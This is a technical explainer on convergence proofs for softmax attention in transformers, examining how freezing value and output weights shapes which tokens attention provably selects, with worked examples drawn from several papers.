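# Frozen value and output weights in convergence proofs for attention

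## What is trained and what is held fixed when a proof studies attention alone?

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, and attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from one position in a text to another. For each position, an attention head assigns a weight to every available token (a word or piece of a word, represented as a vector) and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. Training determines both how much weight each token gets and what the network predicts from the tokens that get weight. To prove what training does to attention, theorists often train only the parameters that set these weights and hold the others constant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher*, describe fixing some of a transformer's parameters as a widely adopted strategy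 in optimization theory.

In practice, training normally updates all these weights together. How far a theorem about attention alone applies to practical training therefore depends on where its proof uses the constant weights. A single attention head is enough to show this.

### One attention head

Take n tokens x₁, …, xₙ and a query token z, the position for which the head computes an output. The query matrix W_Q multiplies z, the key matrix W_K multiplies each token, and the dot product of the results is that token's attention logit:

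aᵢ = (W_K xᵢ) · (W_Q z)

The softmax function turns logits into attention weights:

sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

These weights are positive and sum to one. Only differences between logits matter, and no finite logit gives a weight of exactly zero.

A value matrix W_V then multiplies each token to give its value vector, the head averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and an output matrix W_O passes the average on. In a full transformer an MLP follows (a multilayer perceptron, here two matrices with a nonlinear function between them), and the whole block repeats many times. Most frozen-value proofs stop much earlier, after one head and a linear prediction:

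f = s₁ (u·x₁) + … + sₙ (u·xₙ)

The vector u contains everything that happens to a token after attention has weighted it. For a label y of +1 or −1, *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the token score γᵢ = y (u·xᵢ), the label times the prediction that token i would give alone. The quantity y·f is the average of these scores, weighted by attention. With u fixed, training can raise y·f only by moving attention towards tokens with higher scores, and y·f can never exceed the highest score in the sequence.

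*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) includes a task in which the network must decide whether a string contains one particular symbol. Each symbol has its own logit and output weight, and the prediction is the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus one. An output weight of 2 on the target symbol and 0 elsewhere is ideal. But with uniform attention, a single target among ten symbols gives 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign. Raising the target's logit by 5 lifts its attention weight to about 0.94 and the prediction to about 0.89. The network therefore needs both output weights that distinguish the target from other symbols and attention that concentrates on the target.

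Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Common choices are the squared error, the exponential loss exp(−y·f) and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y·f)). Gradient descent repeatedly moves all trainable weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Many proofs use gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because differential equations are easier to handle than step-by-step updates. Gradient flow leaves out any effects of the step size.

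### Merging the matrices

W_Q and W_K affect the logits only through their product, so theorists replace them with one matrix W = W_Kᵀ W_Q and write aᵢ = xᵢᵀ W z. According to Zhang and colleagues, almost all theoretical work on transformer optimization does this. When z is the same for every input, as with a special classification token, a single vector p can replace W z, giving aᵢ = p·xᵢ. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled step sizes and starting points, gradient descent on W corresponds one to one with gradient descent on p.

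*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2024) merges the value and output matrices into a single product, W_ov, just as it merges the key and query matrices into W_kq. This works because the paper's feed-forward layer is linear, and it would not work with a nonlinear MLP.

Merging the key and query weights changes how the head trains, though not what it can compute, provided the inner dimension of the factors is large enough. Suppose W = AB, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Gradient flow on the merged matrix moves W by −G. If A and B train separately, the chain rule moves W by −(G BᵀB + AAᵀ G), so directions in which the factors are already large grow faster. In *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied separate training with a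 fixed prediction vector. They showed that, under conditions on the data and the initialization, it favours a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which tends to mean low rank. Earlier results showed that merged training favours a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). For attention without the softmax, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a comparison in which merged and separate weights followed markedly different trajectories. A theorem about merged weights therefore idealises training somewhat, even if no weights are frozen.

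### The two coupled gradients

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, reduce the head to the smallest model that still has both logits a and value vectors v₁, …, vₙ, and treat both as free parameters. The output is o = V s, where s = softmax(a) and the columns of the matrix V are the value vectors. The error e is the direction in which moving the output would lower the loss fastest. When the loss is half the squared distance between the output and a target, e is the target minus the output.

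The values are the easy half. A small change in vᵢ changes the output by sᵢ times as much, so gradient flow gives

dvᵢ/dt = sᵢ e

and each value vector moves in proportion to the attention its token receives.

For the logits, the chain rule also needs the derivative of the softmax. Raising aᵢ slightly raises sᵢ at the rate sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) and lowers every other sⱼ at the rate sᵢsⱼ. Together these rates form a matrix, the softmax Jacobian diag(s) − s sᵀ, and

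da/dt = (diag(s) − s sᵀ) Vᵀ e

For a single token this reads

daᵢ/dt = sᵢ e·(vᵢ − o)

A token's logit rises when its value vector has a larger component along the error than the current output o, the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, and falls when the component is smaller. If all value vectors are equal, every difference vᵢ − o is zero and the logits do not change. They also barely change once attention has almost entirely settled on one token, because for each token either sᵢ or vᵢ − o is then close to zero.

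Each equation contains the other group of weights. Take two tokens with scalar values +1 and −1, equal logits, and a current error of +1. The output is 0. The first logit rises at rate ½ and the second falls at rate ½, while both values rise at rate ½. The first token then has more attention, so its value rises faster than the second token's, and the gap between the values grows beyond 2. This wider gap then enters the equation for the logits.

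Freezing V removes the first equation. In the example, the gap stays at 2, and the logits change according to the error and a constant table of values. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) removes the other equation instead, by fixing how much attention goes to one group of tokens and training only the output-value weights. Training then becomes ordinary multi-class classification with an averaged token as input. The paper presents this as a diagnostic, not as a realistic way to train.

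In a real head, the value vectors cannot vary independently, because one matrix produces them for every token of every input. In the model with a single vector u, the gradient for u is the sum over all training examples of the error times the attention-weighted average token. An update prompted by one sequence therefore changes token scores in all the others. The two groups of weights are still coupled, but now across examples as well as within each one.

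### Where the frozen values come from

The frozen values determine the token scores, so the meaning of "selecting the best token" in a theorem depends on where those values came from.

Some proofs allow the fixed prediction vector to be arbitrary. Tarzanagh and colleagues fix this vector, use it to define the token scores, and study which tokens attention selects. In one of their illustrations, each token has three coordinates. The first two feed the logits and the third alone sets the score, so a token anywhere in the plane of the first two can have any score. Allowing any vector makes the result more general, but "optimal" then means optimal according to the chosen vector. The mathematics applies just as well to a ranking produced by a vector unrelated to the task.

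Other proofs fix the value weights in a form that already suits the task. Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, study a head that sees examples of a linear function, each an input with its label, and must predict the label of a new input. Their value matrix has a single nonzero entry, which copies out the labels and stays fixed at 1. The prediction is then an attention-weighted average of the labels in the prompt, so the head only has to learn which examples resemble the new input. They took the form of the matrix from the known optimum for attention without softmax. They leave the entry untrained because theorists commonly fix the last linear layer to study the hidden ones, and because softmax already normalises the output, so there is little need to train a scaling factor. They also show that the restricted form can achieve almost the same loss as the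 unrestricted one. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) makes a comparable choice for a recall task, setting the value matrix to the identity and using an output matrix that turns each attended token into a prediction of that same token.

In staged proofs, the frozen values come from an earlier stage of training. In their 2024 paper on next-token prediction, Huang and colleagues first train on one-token prompts. Softmax over a single position always gives weight 1, so the query-key weights have no effect, and the output-value weights learn which token follows which. They then freeze the output-value weights and train the query-key weights on whole sentences. In their toy grammar, a verb follows a subject and an object follows a verb. After "subject, verb" the right continuation is an object, so attention has to concentrate on the verb. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) relies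 on the same order, since its key-query gradients can direct attention to the correct positions when the output matrices already encode the desired associations.

A milder version of the staged argument treats some weights as constant because they change more slowly than the others. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) considers a late period of training in which the gradients for the value and MLP matrices are of order δ², for small δ, while those for the query and key matrices are of order δ. It treats the slower matrices as constant over that period. This approximates joint training, and its validity depends on the assumption that such a period occurs.

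### Why authors freeze them

Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, prove results both with a fixed prediction vector and with a trained one. When the vector is fixed, each token's score is constant, so the best token in each sequence is known before training starts. Training the vector makes the proof harder because the scores change at every step, and the proof must show that the same token remains the best.

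The other difficulty is smoothness. An objective is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved, and standard arguments then guarantee that gradient descent with steps no larger than 1/L keeps lowering the loss. For the fixed-vector problem, Tarzanagh and colleagues give an explicit L, which is the sum of a term proportional to the norm of the prediction vector and a term proportional to its square. Doubling the norm therefore shrinks the guaranteed step to between a half and a quarter of its size. This is harmless when the vector is fixed, but under joint training with a logistic or exponential loss the norm can grow without limit, and then no single L holds for the whole run.

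Even with the value and output weights frozen, the softmax keeps the problem nonconvex, so gradient descent can still miss the best solution. Sometimes authors fix the values just to be able to finish the calculation. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) suggests that its method could handle a trained low-rank value matrix, but leaves that analysis to future work.

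### Weights that grow forever

Enlarging the logits can always slightly improve a head that should attend to only one token, because softmax never gives the other tokens exactly zero weight. No finite weights are optimal, so proofs instead study the direction in which the weights grow. The weights converge in direction if their norm grows without bound while the weights divided by their norm approach a limit.

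The max-margin idea comes from linear classification and can be shown with two data points. Let the classifier be w = (w₁, w₂) and the points be (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, −½) with label −1. The margin on a point is its label times the classifier's prediction, which gives w₁ for the first point and w₂/2 for the second. Any w with two positive entries classifies both correctly. The max-margin solution is the w of smallest norm whose margins are all at least one, which here is (1, 2). The second weight is larger because the second point lies closer to the origin.

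Now train with the exponential loss exp(−w₁) + exp(−w₂/2), by gradient flow from zero. The equations separate, and the solution is

w₁ = ln(1 + t), w₂ = 2 ln(1 + t/4)

Both weights grow forever. Their ratio w₂/w₁ starts near ½, reaches about 1.4 at t = 100 and 1.8 at t = 1,000,000, and tends to 2. The direction of the weight vector therefore approaches that of (1, 2), although the loss has no term for norms or margins. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this kind of convergence for linear classifiers in general and showed how slow it is. In the example, the loss has fallen to about 0.000005 by t = 1,000,000, but the ratio is still about 10% below its limit.

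For attention, the two points become differences between tokens. Once one token is chosen in each training sequence, the max-margin solution is the smallest vector p for which the chosen token's logit exceeds every other logit in its sequence by at least one. In a sequence of two tokens with a logit gap of exactly one, multiplying that p by 5 raises the chosen token's attention weight from 0.73 to 0.993. The definition works for any choice of tokens that some p can separate from the rest. The token scores affect which of these choices gradient descent selects.

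Some results concern the regularization path instead of gradient descent. For each bound R, the path gives the p with the lowest loss among all p of norm at most R. Theorists use the path as a stand-in for training, with a larger R corresponding to more steps. The path and gradient descent converge to the same direction for linear logistic regression, but they can differ for attention because gradient descent moves gradually from its starting point and may not reach the best solution.

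With frozen values, the ranking of the tokens stays fixed while the logits grow. Joint training also lets the ranking change. This raises the questions of whether attention still ends up on the same positions, how the feedback between attention and values affects training, and whether training still converges, and how fast, when no fixed smoothness constant holds.

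## With fixed values, which positions does attention provably select?

Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that, with the prediction vector u frozen, attention concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each sequence along the regularization path. They prove the same for gradient descent on a single sequence if all the other tokens have equal scores. They also show that without those restrictions, gradient descent can converge to a lower-scoring token.

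### The separation problem

Their fixed-value theorems train only the vector p. A constant matrix W turns token t of sequence i into a key kᵢₜ = W xᵢₜ, and the token's attention logit is p·kᵢₜ. In this notation, the max-margin problem for a choice of one token αᵢ per sequence, which they call ATT-SVM after the support vector machine (the classical max-margin classifier), is

minimise ‖p‖ subject to p·(k of token αᵢ − kᵢₜ) ≥ 1, for every sequence i and every other token t

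The solution to this problem, p*(α), depends on the frozen values only through the choice of α. Tarzanagh and colleagues call the direction of p*(α) globally optimal if αᵢ is the highest-scoring token in every sequence.

Sometimes no p satisfies the constraints. If all labels are +1 and W is invertible, some p always satisfies them for the best tokens, because p can make every logit proportional to the token's score. This construction fails with mixed labels because a label of −1 reverses the ranking by score, but the logits do not depend on the label. Whether any p can still separate the best tokens then depends on the data, and a higher dimension makes separation easier.

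Theorem 1 shows where the regularization path converges if each sequence has a single best token, separation is possible, and the loss is decreasing and reasonably well behaved. As the norm limit R grows, the direction of the best p within that limit converges to that of the globally optimal p*. The proof compares how much attention leaks to the other tokens. At norm R along p*, every logit gap is at least R/‖p*‖, so the leak in a sequence of T tokens is at most T·exp(−R/‖p*‖). Any direction a fixed angle away from p* has a smaller gap in at least one sequence, where the leak is at least exp(−(1 − δ)R/‖p*‖)/T for some δ > 0. The ratio of this leak to the leak along p* therefore grows at least exponentially in R. The score gaps determine how much accuracy is lost to leaked attention. With u frozen, these gaps are constants, so they cannot offset the exponential factor.

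The exponentials come from the softmax, so the theorem also covers the loss −y·f, which has no exponential tail. For linear classifiers, by contrast, the max-margin result relies on the tail of the loss. Unlike in linear classification, the training loss does not go to zero, because y·f cannot exceed the frozen score of the best token.

### Gradient descent on one sequence

Theorem 2 is about gradient descent itself and requires the stronger condition that, within each sequence, all tokens except the best have the same score. Under this condition, the norm of p grows without bound from any starting point if the step size is small enough. If the training set is a single sequence, p also converges in direction to the global optimum.

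The argument asks how fast the loss falls when p moves a little along p*. Let the best token have score γ₁ and attention weight s₁, and let the others share the score γ. For one sequence the rate of decrease is

|ℓ′| · (γ₁ − γ) · s₁(1 − s₁) · (m₁ − m̄)

Here ℓ′ is the slope of the loss, m₁ is the logit that p* would give the best token, and m̄ is the attention-weighted average of the logits it would give the others. Every factor is positive at every finite p, and the last factor is at least one. Moving along p* therefore always lowers the loss, so no finite p is a stationary point and p must grow without bound under gradient descent. Another lemma shows that, once p is long, moving along p lowers the loss at most slightly faster than moving along p*, so p must turn towards p*.

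The frozen values enter through the factor γ₁ − γ. If u were not frozen, this difference could shrink or change sign, and the loss might then rise along p*.

### An example with three tokens

Tarzanagh and colleagues illustrate the theorems with one sequence of three tokens, here called A, B and C, whose keys are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.1, 1). A separate coordinate, which does not affect the logits, determines the scores.

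Suppose C has the highest score. The constraints are −0.1p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1, which separates C from A, and −1.1p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1, which separates C from B. The shortest vector that meets the constraint against A is (−0.1, 1)/1.01. It gives C a logit gap of about 1.10 over B, so it also meets the constraint against B, and the max-margin direction is along (−0.1, 1).

If the frozen scores change so that B is best, the constraints become p₁ ≥ 1 and 1.1p₁ − p₂ ≥ 1, and the solution is (1, 0). The table adds a case in which A is best and gives the direction of the first gradient step from p = 0, where attention is uniform.

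| Frozen scores of A, B, C | Best token | Max-margin direction | First step from p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | C | (−0.1, 1) | along (−0.1, 1) |
| 0, 2, 1 | B | (1, 0) | along (1, 0) |
| 2, 0, 0 | A | (−1, −1.1) | along (−0.9, −1) |

Every row uses the same keys, starting point and training rule. Only the frozen scores differ, and they alone determine which token ends up with the attention. The selected position is therefore an input to the theorem, set by the choice of u, rather than something learned through the query-key weights. Training p provides the direction that separates the selected token from the rest.

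### Why gradient descent can settle on a worse token

Take the scores 0, 1 and 2, so that C is best, but start training at p = (30, 0) instead of zero. The logits of A, B and C are 0, 30 and −3. Nearly all attention is on B, with about e⁻³⁰ left on A and e⁻³³ on C. The direction in which the loss falls fastest is then approximately

e⁻³⁰ (1, 0) + e⁻³³ (−1.1, 1)

The (1, 0) term comes from moving attention from A to B, and the (−1.1, 1) term comes from moving it from B to C. Both moves would improve the prediction by the same amount per unit of attention, but the second term has only 5% of the weight because C has so little attention. As p moves to the right, C's logit falls further behind A's and that share shrinks. The direction of p converges to (1, 0), and attention stays on B although C scores twice as high.

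From (10, 0), the pull towards C has 37% of the weight, which is enough to turn p upwards until C overtakes A and then B. Under gradient flow, the dividing point on this axis lies near (24, 0), where the gradient is so small that no practical run would move. The trap is more realistic when C is only slightly better than B. With scores 0, 1 and 1.1, a start at (5, 0) already ends on B.

To generalise this, Tarzanagh and colleagues define the SVM-neighbours of a chosen token as the tokens that p* separates from it by a margin of exactly one. Far out along p*, these neighbours receive almost all the attention that doesn't go to the chosen token, so they dominate the gradient. A choice of tokens is locally optimal if, in every sequence, the chosen token scores higher than its neighbours. In the example, B's margin over C is 1.1, so its only neighbour is A, and B is locally optimal whenever it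 scores higher than A, however high C's score is. If A and B have equal scores, as Theorem 2 requires when C is best, B is no longer locally optimal and the trap disappears.

By Theorem 3, every locally optimal choice has a cone around its max-margin direction that contains no stationary points above some minimum norm. If gradient descent starts in this part of the cone with a small enough step size, its iterates grow in norm without bound and their direction converges to the max-margin direction. The theorem gives no universal size for the cone or the minimum norm, and in the example the minimum norm depended heavily on the scores.

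Theorem 4 concerns the other directions, those that are not locally optimal. It assumes that all scores within a sequence differ and that the keys are in general position, meaning that they satisfy no special coincidences. If p is optimized within a cone around such a direction, subject to a norm limit, the solutions do not converge to that direction as the limit rises, however narrow the cone. Theorem 4 again concerns regularization paths rather than gradient descent, and so do Theorems 5 and 6, in which u is also trained.

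The evidence that gradient descent converges only to locally optimal directions is experimental. Tarzanagh and colleagues ran 1,000 random problems at each of six dimensions from 2 to 500, with four sequences of six tokens and a random frozen u. In two dimensions, attention often failed to settle on one token per sequence, because the tokens can rarely be separated in so few dimensions. In higher dimensions it usually settled, and the selected tokens were almost always locally optimal. In fewer than 1% of the settled runs, some neighbour had a higher score than the selected token, typically by very little. The share of runs that reached the global optimum rose with the dimension.

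### Why several sequences are harder than one

Theorem 2 guarantees the right direction only for a single training sequence, and Tarzanagh and colleagues show by counterexample that this restriction is necessary. They train on two sequences of two tokens each and reach different limits from two starting points. With only two tokens per sequence, the condition that the other tokens have equal scores holds automatically, so unequal scores cannot explain the different limits.

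A small example of the same kind shows the mechanism. The best token's key exceeds the other's by (1, 0) in sequence 1 and by (−2, 1) in sequence 2. The global solution must satisfy p₁ ≥ 1 and −2p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1, which gives (1, 3). If training starts at (5, 0), sequence 1 attends to its best token with a logit gap of 5, while sequence 2 attends to its worse token with a gap of 10. The softmax in sequence 2 therefore barely responds to changes in p. With the logistic loss and a score difference of 1 in both sequences, sequence 2 contributes only about 1% as much to the gradient as sequence 1. Training continues along (1, 0), which widens the gap in favour of the worse token in sequence 2. Under the definition, that token has no SVM-neighbours because its margin is 2, so it counts as locally optimal even though it doesn't outscore any other token.

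The frozen scores also affect which sequences have the most influence early in training. Once attention is mostly on the best tokens, Tarzanagh and colleagues estimate that a sequence with best score γ contributes a gradient proportional to |ℓ′(γ)|·γ. Sequences with high scores therefore contribute more under the loss −y·f, while those with low scores contribute more under the logistic loss, whose slope decays exponentially. The loss can therefore change the early path of p even when it doesn't change the final direction.

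### Global convergence for many sequences

In the two-sequence example, the updates interfere because moving p along (1, 0) helps sequence 1 but harms sequence 2. Vasudeva and colleagues assume data in which such interference is weak and prove convergence to the global optimum for any number of sequences. In their fixed-decoder theorem, they train the merged query-key matrix W, with a sequence's first token as the query, and hold the prediction vector constant.

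They make two assumptions about the data. As in Theorem 2, all tokens in a sequence other than the best must have equal scores. The tokens must also be nearly orthogonal, meaning that a token's squared norm exceeds its inner product with any non-optimal token of another sequence by a factor of 4nTΥ, where n is the number of sequences, T is the number of tokens in each, and Υ measures how unevenly the frozen scores are spread. The best tokens of sequences with the same label may point the same way, and their inner products must exceed, by the same factor, those between tokens from sequences with opposite labels.

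Random vectors in a high enough dimension satisfy the orthogonality condition. In the Gaussian example that Vasudeva and colleagues give, each label has its own signal vector and the remaining tokens are noise. For n sequences of T tokens, the example needs a dimension of order n²T², up to logarithmic factors. With 100 sequences of 10 tokens, that is a million, far beyond the width of any real transformer. The condition is not necessary, so convergence may well hold more widely, but the theorem does not establish it for realistic dimensions.

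W must start small, so that no softmax is saturated, but it may start in any direction. The main theorem uses normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that every step has the same size. After an initial period, the cosine between W and the global max-margin solution is at least 1 − C/t^(3/4) at step t. Vasudeva and colleagues also state an error of order t^(−3/4) for the distance between the two normalized matrices. But the square of that distance equals 2(1 − cosine), so the cosine bound alone gives only t^(−3/8) for the distance.

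Attention concentrates much faster than its direction converges. The weight on the best token is at least

1 / (1 + (T − 1) e^(−ct))

for a constant c > 0, so the attention on all other tokens vanishes exponentially fast. The normalized steps are responsible for this speed. With two tokens and a logit gap g, plain gradient flow increases g at a rate proportional to s₁(1 − s₁), which is about e^(−g). The gap then grows like ln t, and the leaked attention shrinks only like 1/t. Steps of constant length make the gap grow in proportion to t. Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that plain gradient descent converges globally under the same conditions, though without these rates.

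Their proof shows why a sequence cannot be lost as in the two-sequence example. Whenever W violates a training sequence's margin constraint, the attention on that sequence's best token does not fall. Near-orthogonality makes this possible because updates from other sequences barely change that sequence's logits. They then divide the sequences into those that violate or barely meet their constraints, those that meet them by a small amount, and those that meet them comfortably, and show that the last group contributes too little gradient to spoil the alignment. This comparison requires the ratio of score gaps across sequences to stay bounded, which is automatic when the prediction vector is fixed. When Vasudeva and colleagues train that vector too, they have to prove a similar bound at every step, and the convergence rate they guarantee for W is slower.

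### Separate query and key matrices

Sheen and colleagues found that training the key and query matrices separately favors a small nuclear norm. This can change the learned matrix, but attention still selects the same positions, those of the best tokens, because the constraints on the logits are the same as for a merged matrix.

They use the frozen scores to exclude bad local optima. They require the initial loss to be no greater than that of a model that attends perfectly in every sequence except one, where it puts all its attention on the worse tokens. Gradient flow only lowers the loss, so no sequence can later end up with all its attention on its worse tokens. The loss threshold is made up entirely of token scores, so it is meaningful only because those scores are fixed.

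The requirement on the initial loss can be severe. If attention starts uniform, and in each of 100 sequences the best of 10 tokens leads the others by the same score gap, the initial loss is low enough only if that gap exceeds about 46. Sheen and colleagues also require the other tokens to have equal scores, and the matrices to be either diagonal or specially aligned with the data. They assume rather than prove that the normalized weights converge, and under these assumptions their result identifies the limit.

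### A frozen head that makes the problem convex

For next-token prediction, a suitable choice of frozen weights can remove all bad local optima. In *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) train only the merged query-key matrix. They set the value matrix to the identity and fix a classification head that gives the correct token an output of 1 and every other token an output of 0. They also require the correct next token to appear in the input.

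With this head, the output for the correct token equals the total attention on its copies in the input. The loss is minus the logarithm of that output, so the attention weights serve as predicted probabilities. The model has no positional information, so copies of the same token have equal logits. The loss is then the same as in multi-class logistic regression with logits linear in the trained matrix, so it is convex. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges from any starting point.

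Attention can select more than one token here, because different training sequences can give priority to different tokens. Li and colleagues represent these priorities with a directed graph for each possible last token. Each training sequence adds arrows to the graph for its last token, from the correct next token to the other tokens in the input. If a path leads from a to b but none leads back, a has priority over b. If paths lead both ways, the two tokens belong to the same group (a strongly connected component) and neither has priority.

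Suppose every input contains a, b and a last token k, each once, and the next token is a in two thirds of the cases and b in the rest. Tokens a and b then form one group with priority over k. The trained matrix has two parts. One grows without bound and drives the attention on k to zero, while the other converges to a finite value and splits the remaining attention between a and b 2:1. Li and colleagues prove this decomposition in general. The growing part converges in direction to the solution of a max-margin problem that separates tokens of different priority and gives equal logits to tokens in the same group.

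Global convergence depends on the frozen head and on the loss. Li and colleagues also ran experiments with a more general frozen head, which only has to give the correct token a higher output than any other. They trained attention with this head using both squared and cross-entropy loss. The trained weights aligned more closely with locally optimal solutions than with the global one, so changing the frozen head was enough to lose global convergence.

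### Copying with squared loss

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) studies a task in which a query correlates with one hidden token in a random sequence and the model has to output the token after it. Transformers solve this with two attention heads. One marks each token with its predecessor, and the other, an induction head, finds the match and copies the token that follows. The paper trains whole transformers in its experiments, but its theorem covers only training the induction head's merged query-key matrix, with the predecessor-marking head frozen and the value matrix fixed at the correct one (the identity, for exact copying).

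The theorem uses squared error, which can have minimisers of finite norm, but Gonon and colleagues show that, with high probability over their random data, no finite weights reach zero loss. If training drives the loss to zero and further technical conditions hold, the query-key matrix converges in direction to the max-margin solution for the true matches, and its norm grows like log t. One condition assumes that certain terms specific to squared error become negligible late in training. Gonon and colleagues checked this assumption on one representative successful run.

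They justify freezing the value matrix on the grounds that the problem is strictly convex in that matrix and that the matrix does not interact with the selection of the match. The problem is convex for any given attention pattern, but the best value matrix depends on the pattern. If the attention weights are independent of the tokens they average, and half the attention is on the correct token while the rest is spread evenly over eight others, the best value matrix is about 1.8 times the identity. It is exactly the identity when attention is uniform or perfect. Freezing the value matrix at the identity therefore gives the correct final matrix but leaves out changes that joint training could make before training ends.

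In some of Gonon and colleagues' runs, the cosine with the max-margin solution reached only 0.8 to 0.95 within the training budget. They could not tell whether those runs were still converging slowly or had settled on another direction. It is still an open question whether squared error produces locally optimal directions of the kind Tarzanagh and colleagues found.

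## Can attention find the right positions if the values never move?

The theorems above show that, with frozen values, attention moves to the tokens that those values score highest. Attending to these tokens may not solve the task. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that for one simple task, no fixed choice of output weights works for every version of the task, however well attention is tuned. They also prove that a single step of output training, taken before attention changes, is enough to direct attention to the right symbol.

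### The task and the model

As in the opening example, the task is to decide whether a word contains a particular symbol s, but the alphabet now has d symbols. The starting weights contain no information about which symbol is s. Word lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean d − 1, so they have no upper limit. Each position holds a uniformly random symbol. With this mean length, exactly half of all words contain s, whichever symbol it is.

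The vectors α and β hold the symbols' attention logits and output weights, and γᵢ(w) is the total attention on all copies of symbol i in the word w. The prediction f(w) is again the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus one. The label y is +1 if the word contains s and −1 if not, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all words. The model can bring the loss down to ε or less with the ideal output weights (2 on s and 0 elsewhere) and a logit gap of ln(4d/ε²) between s and the other symbols. For d = 50 and ε = 0.01, this gap is about 14.5.

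### Training attention alone

Proposition 2 states that for any fixed β, at least one target s keeps the loss above a constant (1/32 in the proof) whatever α is. Because the bound holds even for the best possible α, it applies to every training method, not only gradient descent.

The proof takes as its target s the symbol with the smallest output weight. If this weight is 1 or more, the prediction is never negative, and the model accepts every word. If it is below 1, the proof compares a word without s to the longer words made by inserting copies of s. When the attention-weighted average of the output weights on the original word is at least 1, the model fails to reject that word. When the average is below 1, inserting s only mixes in another number below 1, so the model also rejects the longer words, even though they contain s. Softmax can change the proportions of the mixture, but it cannot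 move an average outside the range of the numbers being averaged. For this target, the prediction does not have the right sign on at least one word in sixteen.

Suppose β is frozen at the ideal weights for symbol 1, but the target is symbol 2. A word that contains 2 but not 1 has only symbols with weight 0, so the prediction is −1 for any α. With d = 50, about 17% of all words are like this.

The proposition only guarantees that the model fails for some target. Suppose half of the symbols have output weight 2, the other half have output weight 0, and the target is in the first half. If the target has the highest logit, the zero-weight symbols a middle one, and the other weight-2 symbols the lowest, the model is wrong only on words made up entirely of those other weight-2 symbols, which are less than 2% of words at d = 50. So one frozen vector can work almost perfectly for half of all possible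 targets. It fails for the other half because the argument about inserted copies applies to any target whose frozen weight is below 1. The frozen values therefore don't have to equal the solution, but they must already give the target a weight of at least 1.

### Training the output alone

Proposition 3 reverses the roles. For any fixed α, some target keeps the loss above a constant (1/864 in the proof) whatever β is.

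Here the hard target is the symbol s with the lowest logit. In a word longer than d, a single copy of s gets at most about 1/d of the attention, so its presence barely changes the prediction unless its output weight is about as large as d. A weight that large causes a squared error of order d² on words that contain only s. About one word in d² is of this kind, so the average loss stays above a positive constant.

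This limit applies to the squared error, not to accuracy. With uniform attention, an output weight of 2 on s and 0.999 on every other symbol gives the right sign for all words of up to 1,000 symbols. But most predictions are close to zero, so the squared error is large. The failure in Proposition 2 is more serious because the signs there are wrong.

More heads can make up for fixed attention. With d heads, each fixed on a different symbol, training the output weights only has to pick out the right head. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that a small constant times √d heads is too few, provided the norm of the output weights is at most d^(1/4). They do not know whether the bound on the norm is necessary.

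### Why attention needs informative output weights

Write β̄(w) for the attention-weighted average of the output weights in w. Averaging the earlier equation for a token's logit over all words gives the rate at which the logit of symbol i rises:

E[(y − f(w)) · γᵢ(w) · (βᵢ − β̄(w))]

Here E denotes the average over all words. As before, attention does not move if all output weights are equal.

Now let the output weights differ, but in a way that has nothing to do with s. Only words that contain s affect the target's own logit, because γₛ is zero in the others. In those words y − f = 2 − β̄, so the target's logit rises at the rate

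E[(2 − β̄) · γₛ · (βₛ − β̄)]

When attention starts uniform, this formula applies to every possible target. In any word, the terms γₛ(βₛ − β̄) sum to zero over all symbols, so the rates for the d possible targets also sum to zero. A fixed β that raises the target's logit for some targets must therefore lower it for others.

Han and Ghoshdastidar describe this as attention receiving no signal about the target until the output layer is informative. That is exactly true when the output weights are equal, but slightly overstated when they are random. With small random weights, the target's logit moves roughly twice as fast as another symbol's with the same output weight, because s makes up a larger share of the words the model gets wrong. But whether the target's logit moves up or down depends on whether βₛ is above or below average.

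Theorem 1 uses this to show that training attention first can fail. Attention starts uniform, with any β, and α takes one gradient step of any size before β is set to its best possible value. For d of at least 9, some target still keeps the loss above the constant 1/6912. The proof uses the zero sum to find a target whose logit does not rise. That target gets less than 4/d of the attention in a sizeable share of long words, and the rest of the argument resembles the one for fixed attention. The theorem covers only a single attention step, so it does not settle whether many attention steps followed by output training would also fail.

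### One output step first

Theorem 2 gives a schedule that works for every target. It starts with α and β at zero and has three phases.

In the first phase, β takes one gradient step while attention stays uniform. Every prediction is −1 at the start, so only words containing s produce an error. The step raises each symbol's output weight in proportion to its average share of those words, which is 2/d for s and about 1/d for any other symbol. With d = 50 and a step size of 20, the output weight becomes 0.80 for s and 0.39 for each other symbol.

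In the second phase, α takes one step while β stays fixed. Since s now has a higher output weight than all the other symbols, its logit rises and theirs fall, whichever symbol s is. In the third phase, α stays fixed, which makes the problem convex, and training updates β until the loss is at most ε.

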